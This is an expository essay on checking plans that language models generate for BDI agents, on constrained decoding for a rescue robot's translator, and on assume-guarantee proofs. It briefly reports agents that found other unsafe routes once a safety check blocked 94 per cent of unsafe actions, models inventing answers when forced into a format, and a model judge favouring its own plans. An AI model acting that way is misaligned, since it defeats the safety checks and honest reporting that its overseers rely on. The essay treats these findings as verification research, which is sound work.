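When a language model writes plans before deployment, there is time to examine them with a model checker. Some researchers want agents to obtain new plans mid-task, when they have a goal that nobody wrote a plan for. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this and adds the new plans to the agent's library. The paper leaves validation and verification to future work.

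### How a generated plan gets in

The agents run in JaKtA, a BDI language based on AgentSpeak. A programmer can put the action `generate_plan` in the body of a plan to make the agent call the language model at a chosen point. Alternatively, the interpreter calls the model whenever the agent has no applicable plan for an event. An ordinary BDI agent would give up the intention in that case.

Battistini (2025), in a thesis with the same title, describes the code in more detail and shows that the automatic version is narrower. The automatic version calls the model only if the library contains no plan for the goal. If there are plans but none of their guards hold, it only logs which guards failed. It would therefore not help the searching robot that stops after a report of human(2,1), because that robot has several plans for `leave` but none applies.

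The general part of the prompt explains what a BDI agent is, how AgentSpeak plans work, how to approach planning (for example, by splitting a task into subgoals) and what the answer should look like. The rest describes the agent's situation, giving the goal and its meaning, the goals, beliefs and actions the agent could use, and those it currently has. Programmers attach a short description in ordinary language to each goal, belief and action. These descriptions replace formal preconditions and effects, which AgentSpeak does not record and which Ciatto and colleagues consider laborious to write.

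They place four constraints on the answer:

- No two plans in it may have both the same trigger and the same guard.
- The plans should reuse goals and beliefs that the agent already knows, where these help.
- They may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
- They must not use actions that the agent does not have.

The prompt includes these constraints, but the model may not follow them. A parser then extracts the plans and the interpreter adds them to the library, where a new plan replaces any old one with the same trigger and guard. The interpreter deletes a generated plan if one of its steps fails. Battistini points out that a plan whose steps all succeed may still fail to achieve its goal, since "no verification mechanism is in place".

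### The grid experiment

Ciatto and colleagues tested the system on a grid, using an agent that had the goal reach(home) and no plans. The agent could perceive only the squares around it. They ran the test five times with each of four language models.

| Model | Reached home | Invented goals per run | Invented beliefs per run | Misused goals per run | Misused beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
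| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

"Misused" means that a plan used an existing goal or belief in a way that did not fit its description. A plan can use every predicate properly and still fail. Gemini never misused one but got home once, while GPT-4.1 averaged one misuse per run and always got home.

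Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of only about 50 per cent. Battistini ran 360 more, with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. With descriptions and extra advice in the prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek reached home in 80 per cent of runs, Claude in 66 per cent and Gemini in 11 per cent. Without them, Claude reached home in 7 per cent of runs and the others in none. The generated plans therefore depend heavily on a few lines of ordinary language, and a mistake in those lines could cause the model to generate a faulty plan without producing an error message.

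All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones would very probably do better on such a small task. But a higher success rate would not establish that the next plan is safe to add.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Text that is not a plan, or lacks a trigger or body | Any well-formed plan |
| Known names | Invented actions and predicates | A known action used for the wrong purpose |
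| Satisfiable guards | Plans that can never start | Plans that start at the wrong moment |
| Conflicts with existing plans | Replaced plans, overlapping guards, changes to beliefs that other plans use | Trouble that only a particular order of steps brings about |
| Model checking of the enlarged library | Any run that violates a stated property | A wrong or missing property, and actions that do not work as the simulated environment assumes |

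Parsing is most useful when it leads to a repair. The validator in *SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, checks that each step has its four required lines and names a permitted agent. It returns all the errors it finds so that a language model can correct the plan.

Automatic repair can also hide an error. *LexiCon* (2025), a planning benchmark, replaces a misformatted action with the known action whose spelling is closest. That is reasonable for scoring a benchmark, but a check on a plan library should reject unknown names instead. Suppose a model generates shift(rubble), meaning that the robot should push the rubble aside. The closest action in the lifting robot's program is lift(rubble), so the repaired plan would lift the rubble instead of pushing it.

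The names in a generated plan are easy to check against a list of known ones. The tool CAN-verify (Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, 2023) reports any action that does not exist and any event that no plan handles. Such a check would miss the problem in one of DeepSeek's published answers, where the plan for an agent that is already at home executes `stop`, a real action that stops the whole agent. This does no harm when getting home is the only task, but a rescue robot that returned to base for a new battery would never resume its search.

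A checker must either accept or reject a generated plan that includes an invented goal, meaning one that has no plan yet. Ciatto and colleagues allow such plans, and the interpreter queries the model for the missing plan when it reaches the goal. In Battistini's 360 runs, this kind of repeated request happened only eight times, and the agent never reached home in any of those cases. Rejecting incomplete answers would not have lost any successful runs there, and a checker would not have had to approve a plan with a missing part.

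Guards can fail because of invented beliefs. DeepSeek's answer declared a new belief, visited(Location), but never used it. If a guard had required visited(Location), the plan could never have started, because no sensor or plan adds that belief. If the guard had required its absence, the closed-world assumption would have made the condition true for every location. To find such cases, a checker needs information about what can make each predicate true.

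Plans can conflict even when the answer obeys all four constraints. In one of Claude's answers, the plan for wandering has no guard, so it still applies when the robot is at home. An empty guard differs from the other plans' guards, as the first constraint requires, but it overlaps with all of them. An interpreter that tried this plan first would send the robot away from home again.

Some conflicts show up only when plans run at the same time. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone that analyses dust while taking photographs. The dust task takes the memory and later needs the storage, while the photo task takes the storage and later needs the memory. Each plan works on its own, and the simple checks in CAN-verify detect no errors, but its model checker shows that the combined task sometimes fails. The failures disappear if the drone finishes one task before starting the other.

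Model checking covers all such orders, but invented beliefs increase the computation it needs. A belief that can arrive from outside at any time doubles the number of possible inputs, so three new ones multiply it by eight. The number grows much faster when a belief contains a variable. Battistini's grid has 22 free squares, so visited(Location) stands for 22 separate beliefs and more than four million combinations. A robot can produce only some of these by moving from square to square, but a checker without information about the source of the belief would have to allow them all.

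### Which check would catch the most failures?

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) described 50 planning tasks to language models in ordinary language and checked the answers against formal models that the language models could not see. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance.

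Only 1.3 per cent of the outputs were malformed, so a parser would have caught very few failures. Depending on the prompting method, between 46 and 64 per cent of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible when the plan reached it. These plans made up 89 per cent of the failures. A program that simulated each plan and tested the precondition of every action would have caught all of these plans.

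When the models acted one step at a time, the best result fell to 40 per cent. The agents could ask for the current state before acting but did so for only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, barely reduced the share of runs that ended with an impossible action, from 67 to 66 per cent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that a sound validator should stop such actions before execution, but leave open whether the agents would then recover.

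The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, because the prompting methods being tested were designed for models without built-in reasoning. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models of late 2026 fail. A validator is still useful if failures are rare, because even one impossible action matters if the robot cannot undo it.

A language model used as a judge may also favor its own plans. Battistini had Gemini 2.5 Flash score a sample of the plans that had worked, and it gave Gemini's plans the highest average score, even though Gemini's successful plans took an average of 506 steps to get home, compared with 38 for DeepSeek's.

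A precondition check requires someone to specify each action's preconditions, and Ciatto and colleagues wanted to spare the programmer that work. CAN-verify also requires them, because its programs list what must hold before each action and which beliefs the action adds and deletes. If a language model drafted these lists from the descriptions, someone would have to check the drafts as carefully as any other generated specification.

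### Will the robot ever get home?

Ciatto and colleagues illustrate their design with four plans that a good language model might produce. In slightly simplified notation, with a name in front of each, they are:

```
arrive:   +!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, here);
approach: +!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir) <- move(Dir);
explore:  +!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj, _)
             <- ?random_free_dir(Dir); move(Dir); !reach(Obj);
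choose:   +?random_free_dir(Dir) : free(Dir) & Dir is not here;
```

The question mark makes the agent look for a value, and the underscore stands for any direction. If the object is in the robot's square, the robot has nothing left to do. If it is in a neighbouring square, the robot moves there. Otherwise the robot moves in some free direction and tries again.

These plans pass the first four checks, but they may run forever. If home is far away, the robot can keep stepping north and then south. A model checker would return this run as a counterexample to ◇B there_is(home, here).

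The counterexample is very unlikely if the robot chooses fairly at random. Suppose that the grid is finite and does not change, that every free square has a route to home, and that no square is more than L moves away. The robot has at most eight directions to choose from at each step. Wherever it is, the chance that it gets home within the next L moves is then at least (1/8)^L. The chance that it is still wandering after k rounds of L moves is at most

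(1 − (1/8)^L)^k

which approaches zero as k grows. The robot therefore gets home with probability 1, even though infinitely long runs exist. On an empty five-by-five grid, L is at most 4, and the chance in each round is at least 1 in 4,096. This is a very cautious bound. Battistini's hand-written plans, which explore in the same way, needed 33 steps on average.

But the `choose` plan isn't random, despite the name of its goal. It queries for any free direction, and many interpreters would return the first match in the belief store. Suppose the order is north, east, west, and then the rest, with home in the bottom left corner and the robot in the centre. If nothing is in the way, the robot goes north to the edge and then east to the top right corner. North and east are now blocked, so it goes west. From there east is free again, so it returns to the corner and keeps moving between these two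 squares forever.

Battistini's agent avoided this because its environment included an action that picked a free direction at random. His rule for deleting bad plans would not have helped, because each individual move succeeds.

The formula ◇B there_is(home, here) fails for both versions, so it does not distinguish a plan that almost certainly works from one that never will. By default, CAN-verify checks whether every run succeeds and whether at least one does. These checks can distinguish the two versions because some runs succeed with a random choice, but none do with the fixed order. A probabilistic model checker would give success probabilities of 1 and 0, respectively.

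However, the checker must select plans the same way the interpreter does. CAN-verify lets the agent pick any applicable plan, as the language definition allows, whereas GWENDOLEN takes the first one, as Xu and colleagues point out. With one plan per direction, CAN-verify would find successful runs that an interpreter with a fixed order could never produce. A proof that every run succeeds would still hold for such an interpreter, but a finding that some run succeeds might not. AJPF avoids the mismatch for GWENDOLEN agents because it runs the real interpreter.

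Even a success probability of 1 does not limit how long a rescue takes. When GPT-4.1's plans worked in Battistini's tests, they took 1,033 steps on average. A property with a deadline, such as getting home within 100 moves, would be more useful. The argument also fails if falling rubble cuts the robot off, because all four plans keep it trying indefinitely. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that models rarely identify such situations. The models correctly answered that no plan exists in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks.

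### What a new plan does to an old proof

Adding a plan does not necessarily invalidate every property that a model checker has already proved. The searching robot's property about leaving depends only on how the program adds and removes `leave`, `found`, `empty` and `square`. If a generated plan changes none of these beliefs and replaces no existing plan, the property still holds. A text search can check both conditions. The property about visiting every square is easier to break, because any new plan that runs forever might keep the robot from finishing its search.

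A plan can also preserve both properties and still spoil the search. Suppose the base is at (0,0) and a language model writes this plan for a robot with a weak battery:

```
+!reach(base) : { B battery_low } <- move_to(0,0);
```

The robot has just set off for (1,1). Its program records the new position before the motors start, so it already believes it is there. The battery warning arrives, the new plan redirects the robot to the base, and its sensor detects nobody at (0,0). When the search resumes, the robot still believes it is at (1,1), so it marks (1,1) as empty without having looked there.

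Running AJPF again would not reveal this, because the robot did believe at one moment that it was at (1,1), and it leaves only when it believes the area is empty. The hand-written plans always update at(X,Y) when they call move_to, but this convention isn't written down anywhere.

Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, make such conventions explicit. They describe each action by what must hold before it and what holds afterwards:

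{at(X1), X1 ≠ X2} move(X1,X2) {not at(X1), at(X2)}

The change of position is now part of the action, so a plan cannot omit it. A plan is valid in their sense if every action's precondition holds when the plan reaches that action, assuming the descriptions are correct and nothing else changes the world. If an action breaks down, the agent may replace part of a plan's body as long as the replacement is what they call "rational", meaning that the new version is valid and still achieves the plan's original postconditions from its original preconditions.

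In their example, a Mars rover can no longer drive directly from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2. A conventional planner finds a detour through waypoint 3, and the agent adds it to all three mission plans. One of these missions starts at waypoint 3, so the rover now drives to waypoint 1, back to waypoint 3, and then on to waypoint 2. This is wasteful but rational, because the definition compares only the beginning and the end.

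For the same reason, it would accept a detour through a place the rover must avoid. A rational replacement preserves what the plan achieves but not necessarily what it avoids on the way, so such a safety property needs a new check. Cardoso and colleagues include one in their design, but they describe AJPF only as a "potential route" to verifying the changed library and did not run it in their experiment.

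The descriptions can also become outdated, for example if sand slows the wheels. If the rover then learns a new description, as Stringer and colleagues propose, any proof that relied on the old one needs checking again.

### Is there time to check during a mission?

The language models in Battistini's tests took about 1.5 seconds on average to answer, and 6.1 seconds at most. The first four checks are text searches and small logic problems, so they should add little time. Model checking is much slower: AJPF took about half a minute for the searching robot and over an hour for the satellite. Newer computers would shorten these times but wouldn't change how they grow as the problem gets larger. For a cleaning robot, the time CAN-verify needed to build its model rose exponentially with the number of floors, from a few seconds to a few hours. Xu and colleagues do not see this as a problem in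 practice because they intend the tool to be used at design time.

The strategy formulas behind the plans that Léveillé generates in advance are also slow to check. For an agent with incomplete information, checking them is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Whether a delay matters depends on the goal. Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the new plan, so the agent can continue its other work. A searching robot could then wait half a minute for a checked route to its base, but an aircraft without brakes could not wait that long. Cardoso and colleagues assume a regular offline period, such as the night, when a solar-powered rover has to stand still anyway.

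Checking a plan is also more useful if the agent can reuse it. In Battistini's successful runs, GPT-4.1 wrote all its plans with variables, as in reach(Obj), whereas DeepSeek almost always wrote plans for one specific object. A plan with variables saves later requests, but the check must cover every object the variable can stand for.

If there is no time for a full check, the developers can limit what an unchecked plan may do. For example, the lifting robot could accept new plans that move it or send messages, but reject any that contain lift(rubble) or set a goal that leads to lifting. This check is quick, and properties about when the robot may start lifting would still hold if the new plan also did not change the beliefs they depend on. However, a new plan could still drive the robot onto an unstable slab, because the check allows movement.

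When a check rejects a plan, the agent still needs a better one. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which a safety check blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A BDI agent can return the counterexample to the language model and ask again, but it needs a limit on attempts and a hand-written plan for when it reaches that limit. For the rescue robots, this plan could be to stop and radio the team, and AJPF can check it before the mission starts.

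## What does a fixed predicate vocabulary guarantee?

Restricting what an unchecked plan may do preserves some proofs without a new model check. The rescue team can similarly restrict the translator's output to the nine predicates from human(0,0) to human(2,2). The usual method is constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate a given grammar. This prevents malformed predicates such as human(kitchen), but it can make well-formed but false ones, such as human(1,1), more common.

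### One token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and ordinary decoding draws one of them and appends it to the output. For constrained decoding, a developer first writes a grammar for the permitted outputs:

```
output ::= "human(" digit "," digit ")"
digit  ::= "0" | "1" | "2"
```

The vertical bar means "or". The decoder then repeats four steps until the output is complete:

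1. A parser reads the output so far and lists every token that could still lead to a complete output in the grammar.
2. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking).
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again (renormalising).
4. It draws a token from the new distribution and appends it.

If p(t | u) is the model's probability for token t after the partial output u, and A(u) is the set of allowed tokens, the decoder draws an allowed token with probability

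q(t | u) = p(t | u) / Σ p(t′ | u), with the sum over all t′ in A(u)

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this method, which needs no extra training but requires the decoder to have access to the model's probabilities at every step.

Suppose the woman says that her sister is in the kitchen, "two, one on your map". With invented probabilities, the translation could go like this:

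| Output so far | Model's probabilities | After masking and renormalising | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `The` 0.50, `human(` 0.40, `Sorry` 0.10 | `human(` 1 | `human(` |
| `human(` | `2` 0.60, `kitchen` 0.25, `1` 0.10, `two` 0.05 | `2` 0.857, `1` 0.143 | `2` |
| `human(2` | `,` 0.90, `)` 0.10 | `,` 1 | `,` |
| `human(2,` | `1` 0.80, `2` 0.10, `one` 0.10 | `1` 0.889, `2` 0.111 | `1` |
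| `human(2,1` | `)` 0.95, `,` 0.05 | `)` 1 | `)` |

The probability of this output is 0.857 × 0.889, or about 76 per cent. In the other 24 per cent of runs, the decoder draws a different digit and outputs the wrong square.

### What the proof gains

Every finished output is one of the nine predicates. A model check that covered all nine therefore still holds with the translator in place. A sentence written to manipulate the model can change which square it names, but can't make it produce an input that the check didn't cover.

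This assumes that the grammar matches the list used in the check and that the decoder works properly. In tests reported in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), enforcing a grammar raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. An output can still be invalid if, for instance, it reaches a length limit before its closing bracket. The robot therefore still needs a simple filter that accepts only the nine complete predicates.

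A short list of predicates also gives a stronger guarantee than a general grammar for logic. Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, enforced a grammar for first-order logic, but the solver still couldn't run some of the results. One reason was that a model could use the same predicate with one argument in one formula and two in another, which their kind of grammar cannot forbid.

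The list can also change as the situation changes. Albinhassan and colleagues recompute the allowed tokens after every action in a plan to enforce their symbolic model of the household. A rescue translator could drop squares that the searching robot has already checked. But if the robot's sensor had missed someone in one of them, the translator could no longer output the correct report.

The output can still be false or incomplete. The translator omits facts that have no predicate, such as the smell of gas. This grammar also allows only one predicate per report, so if a survivor mentions two people, the translator leaves one out.

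### Masking changes the odds

The output may not even be the permitted one to which the model assigns the highest probability. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted Mixtral-8x7B to write a binary string ending in 1, which it did about 90 per cent of the time. When they enforced a grammar that accepts 00000 and all five-digit strings starting with 1, that share fell to 30 per cent.

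The decoder allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit because each can start a valid string. But after drawing 0, it can only produce 00000, which the model would almost never have written on its own. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect with the same grammar. If a model assigns every string equal probability, 00000 should appear in one of every 17 outputs, but with masking it appears in half of them.

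The same can happen to the rescue translator. Suppose a survivor says, "She's in room 12, that's two, one on your map." After `human(`, the model gives `1` a probability of 0.6 and `2` a probability of 0.4. After `human(1`, it gives `2` a probability of 0.9, because it is writing the room number, and a comma a probability of 0.1. Suppose the rest of each output is certain.

| Output | Without masking | Among valid outputs only | With masking |
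|---|---|---|---|
| human(12) | 54% | – | 0% |
| human(2,1) | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| human(1,1) | 6% | 13% | 60% |

The model assigns almost seven times as much probability to human(2,1) as to human(1,1), but masking makes human(1,1) the more common output. A decoder that always picks the most likely token would produce human(1,1) every time.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking never makes the right answer less likely, as long as the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits that answer. The example is consistent with this, since human(2,1) stays at 40 per cent. But they count a malformed output as just another wrong answer. The lifting robot ignores human(12), as it would human(kitchen), but masking replaces that harmless error with human(1,1), a false alarm that sends the robot to the wrong square.

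Park and colleagues show how to correct the probabilities. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints, would finish with a valid output. That chance is 0.1 after `human(1` and 1 after `human(2`, so the weights are 0.06 and 0.40, which gives 13 and 87 per cent again. Most grammars allow far too many continuations to calculate this chance exactly. Park and colleagues estimate it from earlier samples, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), their method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model once for each grammar to predict the correction. By a standard measure, this brought the distribution on average four to five times closer to the right one than masking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long.

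The rescue team can avoid the problem because its vocabulary has only nine predicates. Software can calculate the language model's probability for each complete predicate, then either choose one at random in proportion to those probabilities or take the most likely one.

### When no predicate fits

Suppose a man says only, "I'm so cold." The model gives a probability of 0.97 to words that would begin explaining that he gave no location, and 0.03 to `human(`. Masking raises the probability of `human(` to 1, and the decoder then picks a square he never mentioned. Correcting the probabilities does not help, because all nine permitted outputs are wrong.

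*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how models respond to questions that cannot be answered. In one test, 13 models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post. They could see that the post had 870 replies but could not read them. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it invented a reaction in 2 per cent of trials. When it had to fill in a form with required fields, it invented one in all 40 trials. When each field also allowed a value such as "insufficient evidence", it never invented one.

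Adding such a value didn't help every model. All nine open-weight models in the test still invented reactions in 60 to 100 per cent of trials. Usman then had the decoder enforce the form on five of them. In about 200 trials, they never used the value in the three most important fields, although they used it 12 times in a fourth. These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. In all 40 of its trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained in prose why it could not fill in the required fields honestly, which masking would have prevented it from doing.

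Larger models also choose wrong options when they should choose none. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice maths questions, leaving nine wrong ones, and instructed the models to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 11.6 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7 per cent. Lack of knowledge explains little of this, since GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2 per cent of the time on questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run.

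On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31.2 per cent of the time when the prompt included only the penalty for wrong answers, and 9.1 per cent when it also included a note that there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect.

The translator's grammar should therefore include a way out, and the prompt should explain when to use it:

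```
output ::= "human(" digit "," digit ")" | "none" | "unknown"
```

Here `none` means the report does not place anyone in the rubble, and `unknown` means someone is trapped but the square is unclear. The robot can ignore `none`, but after `unknown` it should ask the survivor again or alert the rescue team. If `unknown` becomes a belief, the model check has to cover it too. ChatBDI's similarity threshold serves a related purpose.

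### Does a required format reduce accuracy?

Requiring a format might also make the model worse at the task. Lee and colleagues tested this with ten models on maths, science, logic and writing, in four formats, including JSON. On the reasoning tasks, the six open-weight models averaged 61.5 per cent when they answered freely, 57.3 per cent when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7 per cent when the decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt. Three of the four closed models, all recent, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format.

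*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 percentage points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that enforcement maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which favours enforcement, while Lee and colleagues still tried to extract the answer when an output did not parse. The effect also varies between models and formats, so a team has to test the model and grammar it plans to use. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths with an enforced XML grammar because it wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculation, but it lost nothing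 with JSON.

The experiments by Raspanti and colleagues are closer to the translator's job, because the language model only translates and a solver does the reasoning. They tested 13 open models on logic problems and arithmetic word problems. These four cases show how differently validity and accuracy can change:

| Model and task | Valid, free | Valid, enforced | Correct, free | Correct, enforced |
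|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, logic, no examples in the prompt | 41% | 90% | 23% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B, arithmetic, no examples | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic, five examples | 87% | 100% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, arithmetic, five examples | 96% | 99% | 56% | 36% |

Enforcement helped most when a model did not know the notation. The smallest model in the table went from producing no valid output to producing only valid output, but 85 per cent of that output was wrong. The largest model already wrote valid output almost every time, and enforcement made its output much less accurate.

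Letting the model reason before it follows the format usually helps. When the models in Lee and colleagues' tests answered freely and reformatted the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. The rescue translator could work out who is where in ordinary language, then apply masking only to the final predicate. This takes longer, but the model check still covers the result because the robot receives only the predicate.

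### The notation matters too

The choice of formal language affects how often a translation is right. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had seven models translate the same logic problems into four notations for a solver. Average accuracy ranged from 45.8 per cent with Pyke, a rule language, to 65.3 per cent with the standard notation of first-order logic. A second notation for first-order logic, using the same solver, reached 60.4 per cent. The best notation differed from model to model.

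Names matter even more in an earlier paper. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini with answer set programming, another rule language. On one dataset, the model solved 42.4 per cent of the problems with meaningless predicate names such as p1 and 70.4 per cent with readable names. It solved 95.6 per cent when the example in the prompt was also marked as code and had explanatory comments. On a second dataset, all of these changes together produced a smaller gain, from 49.2 to 69.8 per cent.

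Names make no difference to a model checker, so developers can choose names that suit the language model. If survivors talk about rooms, the grammar could permit human(kitchen), and a fixed table could convert it to human(2,1). People can check the table line by line, and the language model no longer has to work out coordinates.

Negation is harder because answer set programming, like GWENDOLEN, has two kinds, one for statements that are false and one for statements that cannot be derived. The models sometimes combined the two signs in a way the language does not allow. A grammar can block that combination, but it can't ensure that the model uses the right kind of negation.

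### Masking or trying again?

Instead of masking, the software can let the model write freely, reject anything outside the vocabulary and try again. This supports the proof equally well, because only permitted predicates reach the robot. Retrying with the same prompt also preserves the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, as Park and colleagues point out. But it can take many attempts. If a share v of outputs is valid, getting one takes an average of 1/v attempts, which is about two in the example with room 12 and 100 if only 1 per cent of outputs are valid.

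For the report about room 12, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | human(2,1) | human(1,1) | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| One attempt and a filter | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Up to three attempts and a filter | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| Scoring all nine predicates | 87% | 13% | 0% |

A limit on attempts is essential when no predicate fits. For the man who is cold, three attempts without masking would correctly produce nothing in 91 per cent of cases. Without a limit, the software would keep trying until the model invented a square, which would take 33 attempts on average.

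Repeating the same prompt works only if the decoder draws tokens at random, because a decoder that always takes the most likely token would make the same mistake each time. Some systems therefore show the model an error message before the next attempt. This can correct a misplaced bracket, but it changes the probabilities and may push the model to name a square when it had good reason not to. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) proposes accepting some distortion in return for fewer new attempts.

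Scoring all eleven outputs (nine squares plus `none` and `unknown`) is the best choice if the software can read the model's probabilities. It takes a fixed amount of time and avoids the distortion that masking causes. It also shows how close the runner-up was, so if human(2,1) and human(2,2) score almost the same, the robot can ask the survivor again before the lifter sets off.

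## What still follows when the agent's beliefs may be false?

A translator restricted to permitted predicates can still choose the wrong one, and the verified core then reasons correctly from a false belief. Any guarantee about the actual person in the rubble depends on the sensors, the motors, the translator and the survivors. Engineers track these dependencies with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove a property of one component for every input it might receive, state what they assume about everything else, and derive a property of the whole system.

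Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the rule like this:

```
⟨A, M1, P⟩      ⟨true, M2, A⟩
-----------------------------
     ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, P⟩
```

The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that every system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. M1 ∥ M2 means the two components running together, and "true" means no assumption. Here, M1 is the robots' programs and M2 is everything around them. If the programs guarantee P whenever A holds, and their surroundings satisfy A, then the whole system has property P.

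A model checker can establish the premise about M1, but the premise about M2 is hard to prove. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove for their own system, in which a neural network interprets camera images, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. The premise is no easier to prove for a language model that interprets what earthquake survivors say.

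### How the searching robot finds the person

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* applies this kind of reasoning to the searching robot. The model check supplies the thoroughness property: if the robot never believes that it sees a person, it will eventually believe of each square that it is there. The aim is to prove that the robot actually finds the person, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes that it sees a person. This takes three assumptions:

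- **Correct sensors:** the robot believes that it sees a person if and only if the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement:** the robot believes that it is in a square if and only if it is in that square.
- **Stationary person:** there is a person on the grid who always stays in the same square.

In symbols, the result is

(□correct_sensors ∧ □correct_movement ∧ ∃(X,Y) □at(human,X,Y)) ⇒ ◇found_human

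The Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover, proved this automatically for a 3 by 3 grid. The argument is also short enough to do by hand. Suppose the person is lying in (2,1).

1. If the robot ever believes that it sees a person, correct sensors mean that the two are in the same square at that moment. The robot has found the person.
2. If the robot never believes this, the thoroughness property says that it will at some moment believe it is in (2,1). Correct movement means that it really is there, and the person has not moved. Correct sensors then mean that the robot believes it sees a person, which contradicts the supposition. This case therefore cannot occur.

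Dennis and colleagues point out that the proof fails if the person can move, because someone who crawls from an unchecked square into a checked one might never share a square with the robot.

The published program violates the assumption of correct movement, because it records each new position before the motors start. Read strictly, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to any run in which the robot moves. The argument still works under a weaker assumption, that whenever the robot records a new square, it reaches that square and takes a sensor reading before it records another. A plan that diverts the robot mid-move, such as the one for a low battery, violates even this assumption.

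### Misses and false alarms

The "if and only if" in the assumption of correct sensors combines two claims. The first is that there are no false alarms, so if the robot believes it sees a person, the person is there. The second is that there are no misses, so if the person is there, the robot believes it sees them. Step 1 of the argument needs only the first claim, and step 2 needs only the second.

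Suppose the sensor can miss people but never raises a false alarm. Step 1 still works, so whenever the robot believes that it sees someone, someone is there, even if the person moves around. But the robot may drive past the person and conclude that the area is empty. The message to the lifting robot also contains the square, so its accuracy still depends on correct movement.

Now suppose the sensor can raise false alarms but never misses anyone. Step 2 still works, so if a person is lying still on the grid, the robot will eventually believe that it sees someone. But a false alarm may lead it to believe this in the wrong square, call the lifter there and leave. If the robot searches the whole grid and never believes that it sees anyone, it is right that nobody is lying there, which would not follow if the sensor could miss people.

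The proof requires only that the sensor gives no false alarm in the squares the robot visits before (2,1) and doesn't miss the person in (2,1). But nobody knows in advance where the person is, so the assumption has to cover every square.

With a translator, each half depends on the speaker as well as the language model. If a survivor says "two, one" when her sister has crawled to (2,2), a faithful translation produces a false belief. If nobody reports the sister, the robots miss her however good the language model is.

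The table groups the two robots' properties by what they require of the component that supplies beliefs about people (a sensor or a translator). The properties that require something of this component also require the motors to work, and most require the person to stay in place.

| Property | What it requires of the source of beliefs |
|---|---|
| The searcher believes that it may leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty | Nothing |
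| If the searcher believes that it has found someone, it eventually sends the lifter a message | Nothing |
| If the lifter believes that a person is in (2,1), it eventually intends to free them or believes that they are free | Nothing |
| The lifter never digs in a square without a person | No false alarms |
| If the searcher has covered the grid and seen nobody, nobody is lying there | No misses |
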